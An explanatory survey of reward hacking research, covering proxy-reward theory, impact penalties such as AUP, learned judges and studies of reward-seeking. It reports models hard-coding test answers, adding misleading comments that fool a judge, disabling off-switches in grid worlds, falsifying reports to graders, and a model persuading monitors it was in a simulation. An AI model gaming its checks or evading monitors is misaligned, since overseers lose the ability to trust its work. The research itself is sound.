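Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the return on one while lowering the return on the other. The main theorem covers all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, in any finite environment. It shows that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that gives every policy the same return is safe but useless, because it gives the optimiser no reason to prefer one policy over another.

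One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. All three rooms matter equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can pick any set of rooms, the omission does no harm, because none of the eight possible sets scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

This changes once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on a random 60% of days, scores 0.6 on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower.

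The theorem holds because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two sets of weights point in different directions, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. For example, the robot can clean the attic one percentage point more often and the kitchen two points less often, which raises the proxy by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.01.

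Any set of policies with room for small changes in every direction has the same problem. Skalse and colleagues show that such sets include the set of all policies nearly optimal for the proxy and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. The set of all policies within a small KL divergence of a reference model is another example, so a KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't make the proxy unhackable.

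Over a finite set of policies, by contrast, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The policies a neural network can represent fall between the two cases. They vary continuously but usually don't include every possible policy, so the theorem may not strictly apply. Skalse and colleagues give examples of policy sets of this kind where a safe simplification exists and others where it doesn't.

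### A penalty is part of the proxy

A reward R minus a weighted cost λC is itself a reward, so the theorem covers fixed penalties. Suppose the designer wants to maximise R − λC*, where C* is the real violation, but can measure only C. Unless the two totals rank all policies in the same order, or one of them is the same for every policy, some change in behaviour raises the measured total and lowers the real one. A larger λ doesn't fix this, because it puts more weight on the same faulty measurement.

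A limit has the same weakness, because the theorem also applies to the two costs themselves. Suppose a detector recognises edits to the tests but not answers that a coding model hard-codes to pass them:

| Policy | Edits tests | Hard-codes answers | Measured violations | Real violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

A limit of 1% rules out A and accepts B. An adaptive multiplier would rise until the model stopped editing tests and then fall, even if the model had replaced the edits with hard-coding. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to maximising a reward, but it avoids the problem only if the measure of violation is better than the measure of reward.

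The theorem counts any reversal, however small and whether or not training would encounter it, so it can't be used to predict how much harm a proxy will do in practice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It even counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing agent solving climate change, which nobody expects training to discover. They suggest ignoring small reversals, or weighting each one by the chance that training encounters it.

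Laidlaw and colleagues use a more forgiving definition, under which a proxy is hackable only if the best policy for it does worse than a familiar base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected rewards are not hackable in this weaker sense. This guarantees that training won't produce a policy worse than the base policy, which is often what a developer needs, but the optimised policy may still miss most of the possible improvement.

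The theorem also helps to explain why removing actions can work better than penalising them. It still applies to the policies that remain, but the proxy and the true reward may now agree on them. In Countdown-Code, if the model can edit neither the problem file nor the check, the only way to pass is to solve the puzzle. This restriction removes the policies that the test misjudged, without changing the test itself. In ordinary software work, a model that can't edit the tests can still hard-code the answers, so the proxy remains hackable.

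### Penalising side effects without listing them

Designers can't list everything an agent might damage, but they can penalise any large effect on the world. This might remove the need for an accurate measure of each kind of harm. Researchers have examined the failures of this approach unusually carefully, so it is a good test of whether a clever enough measure can avoid the problem.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts β·d(s; s′) from the reward at every step, where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures how far the two differ. If d measures only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, breaking one vase incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred. The same problem arises when an agent can push a box either aside or into a corner. It can't restore the original arrangement exactly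 in either case, so both routes incur the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter one, which pushes the box into the corner.

Relative reachability instead asks how many states the agent can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already at x, and shrinks as the number of steps needed to get there grows. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that pushing the box into the corner puts 60% of states out of reach and pushing it aside puts 5% out of reach. The corner route earns two more points of reward but its penalty is 0.55β larger, so the agent pushes the box aside if β is above about 3.6 and the penalty applies only once. In the experiments, relative reachability produced near-optimal behaviour in the box environment with every baseline, although nobody had told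 the agent that corners were bad.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachability with the ability to pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, and uses

reward − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return on auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Breaking a vase changes the prospects for every goal that involves the vase. Surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 of them, but five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box environment.

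The penalty can also cause failure when its weight, λ, is too high. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary return to zero, so the fraction equals 1. If the reward for the goal is 1, finishing earns 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes when λ is above 1.

### The baseline and the offsetting problem

The agent's starting state is a natural baseline, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would happen without it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or AUP's measure took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change.

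Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this but creates another problem, called offsetting. In a second environment, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. If the penalty for this deviation is 2 per step for the remaining 15 steps, leaving the vase safe brings a total penalty of 30. The agent can avoid most of that penalty by collecting the 50, then putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. In the experiments, agents with several versions of the penalty did this.

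The remedy is the stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced and Krakovna and colleagues adapted. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Taking the vase off the belt incurs one penalty, leaving it alone incurs none, and putting it back incurs another, so the agent no longer gains by undoing its work.

But comparing only the next moment misses delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt changes little at first, and by the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To catch this, the agent has to predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it did nothing from the start of that step.

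Turner and colleagues tested different combinations on five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person:

| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| AUP, planning with a perfect model | None |
| AUP, learning without a model | Off-switch |
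| AUP, starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, never-acting baseline | Vase |
| AUP, penalising only decreases | Off-switch |
| Original relative reachability | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

The off-switch test shows why AUP penalises increases in ability as well as decreases. An agent that avoids shutdown can pursue more goals afterwards, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch. Model-free AUP failed this test because it looks only one step ahead. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, disabling the switch at the first opportunity incurs a penalty of only 1, because the agent could still disable it a step later. Comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250.

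Each of these flaws was found because someone thought of it and built a test for it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes others that the stepwise baseline leaves unsolved. Sometimes the designer wants the agent to offset its effects. For example, an agent going shopping opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline with predictions, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel that penalty. If the measure penalises changes in either direction, saving the vase would add a second penalty.

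Krakovna and colleagues later proposed allowing all offsetting and continuing to reward the agent for a completed task, so that the agent has a reason not to undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. They conclude that offsetting remains an unsolved problem.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either, since a car on a motorway would crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, where inaction always leads to a crash, the agent wouldn't be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. In a chaotic environment, any action changes nearly everything in the long run, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting, while a weak one fails to prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as agents become better at predicting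 the detailed effects of their actions.

The web post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that under the stepwise baseline an agent can defeat every such measure by building a second agent. This is probably because the second agent keeps working while the first does nothing, so the baseline already includes its later effects.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP from Q-values to any scoring function and adjusts the penalty weight λ during use, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But the guarantee can cover only outcomes that someone recognises as undesirable, and side-effect penalties were meant to remove the need for that recognition.

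### When a learned model measures the violation

A trained cost model or a language model judge usually measures harm, dishonesty or poor style. These models make mistakes even on ordinary data. For example, the counselling reward model of Baldo and colleagues was wrong in about a fifth of test comparisons.

That figure comes from a fixed set of responses, and training changes the responses. Suppose a judge catches 99% of a coding model's exploits, and the 1% it misses all contain a comment claiming that the tests were faulty, which leads the judge to accept them. A caught exploit gets a reward of −1 and a missed one gets 1. With a KL weight of 0.25, the best policy makes missed exploits e⁸, or about 3,000, times more common relative to caught ones. About 97% of the remaining exploits then contain the comment, so the judge's detection rate falls from 99% to 3% although the judge hasn't changed.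 If the misses had been random, the model couldn't have learned to produce them more often.

Real judges seem to have this problem. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, real judges prevented less hacking than simulated detectors that were similarly accurate but made random errors. After Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model, a new policy exploited mostly different faults. Neither experiment measured how quickly a judge's error rate rises during training, which a developer would need to know to decide how often to replace the judge.

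Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. But Yang and colleagues describe training systems in which an earlier version of the same model labels the preferences. A judge so closely related to the policy may well share its blind spots.

A model can also mislead a judge that it has never trained against. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the three security incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors missed the most serious incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded them. The company's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have stopped two of the three incidents. Three cases are too few to rank the methods,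 but the failure shows the risk of letting the policy write part of the evidence that a monitor judges.

Penalties and limits have worked best where a program can fully check for violations, as with length, contact with lava or changes to a file. Where a learned model does the checking, the evidence favours limiting how far training optimises the score or, where possible, removing the opportunity to exploit it. Penalising exploits can still help if the search for new ones continues throughout training, as in Dynalize.

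### Larger networks and sudden failures

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made the first systematic attempt to find out how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulations: traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of about 100 to 10,000.

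In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those it fell abruptly at some size, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. The clearest example is the exploit described earlier, in which blocking an on-ramp raises average speed but lengthens journeys. Smaller networks let the controlled car merge, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp permanently.

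The nine proxies include a useful comparison. Four of them measured the right things but gave a term too little weight, much like a penalty that is too low. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured it in only part of the environment:

| Fault in the proxy | Cases | True reward fell with size |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong or partial measure | 5 | 4 |

The numbers are small, but they suggest that a stronger optimiser is more dangerous when the measure is wrong than when only the weight is wrong. A wrong weight was sometimes harmful too. In Riverraid, where the proxy put too little weight on smooth flying, larger networks did no damage but longer training did.

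The diabetes agent shows that such a failure can look reasonable. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the patient's expected cost. Larger networks reduced the risk further by giving more insulin, but this made treatment more expensive. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the extra insulin had to prevent at least one visit for about every 4,200 units to pay for itself, and it prevented fewer than that.

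Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true reward usually remained strongly correlated even under policies that exploited the proxy, so a good correlation gave little protection. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each detector they report did poorly on at least one task, where it had less than a 60% chance of ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one. Guessing would give 50%.

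These networks were tiny by current standards. The language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* performed best at almost the same distance from their starting points, whatever their size. Size alone may therefore matter less than whether the larger model can do something the smaller one couldn't, such as hold a car on a ramp. If so, tests on a smaller model may not reveal that a larger one will fail.

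### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

A stronger model might find more exploits and also learn to infer what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives an example from late in a training run. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give the answer the grader would reward, and answered 4.

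Reading a model's reasoning for such remarks isn't a reliable measurement, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without stating them. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the beliefs and watched the behaviour:

1. They wrote artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, implying that graders reward one style of Python code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different style.
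2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the first style.

The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If the first copy uses it in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model with only one belief might adopt the style on the assumption that the user wanted it too.

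Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a capabilities-only training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient in general.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The model's beliefs about the grader made little difference to its honesty early in training but a large difference late in training.

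To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. The gap was 86 points for the one based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for the one based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned to hack less deeply. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b result shows that a model can have a moderate gap without being deliberately trained to hack.

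A model might respond to a penalty by revising its beliefs about what the grader rewards, without changing what it is trying to do. It would then behave well wherever it expected a penalty and might behave differently elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues argue for this from earlier work, including the MacDiarmid study, but they didn't test it by penalising a model and measuring the gap again. Their main result also comes from a single training run and from versions of the model that OpenAI never released. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make honesty depend on the grader, but weaker evidence about how released models behave.

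### Newer models and better training

In a more recent assessment, Anthropic built a simulated security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. In every such run, the newer models first wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

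The drop from 80% to 30% is evidence against the simplest pessimistic view, that each generation must behave worse than the last. Anthropic thinks changes to its training environments caused the drop. It supports this with the finding that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, the habit of reading evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of that habit, and the habit didn't become more common during the training runs it examined, so the habit may not come from training that rewards the wrong thing.

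The same assessment says that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning "becomes harder as models advance". This is the judgment of a company with access to the training runs, but the assessment gives no measurement of the trend. The company's testing before release hadn't revealed misalignment of this severity, and its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked some runs with internet access. A later search covered about 481 million. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on asking the model.

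A stronger model may have less incentive to cheat on the same problems, because once honest work succeeds often enough, it earns more reward than an exploit that the developer penalises. This advantage disappears if the model also finds exploits that the detector misses, or if developers give it harder problems, as they normally do.

The evidence therefore favours different remedies for a stronger optimiser, depending on whether the check covers every exploit. If it does and the penalty is large enough, more optimisation should lead to more honest solutions, and a fixed penalty can keep working. Blocking the exploit also works for as long as the barrier holds. If the check is incomplete, a penalty weight or detector that worked on one model needs to be tested again on the next, preferably during training and with a measure that the training didn't use. Adaptive weights need the same testing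 because they respond only to measured violations.
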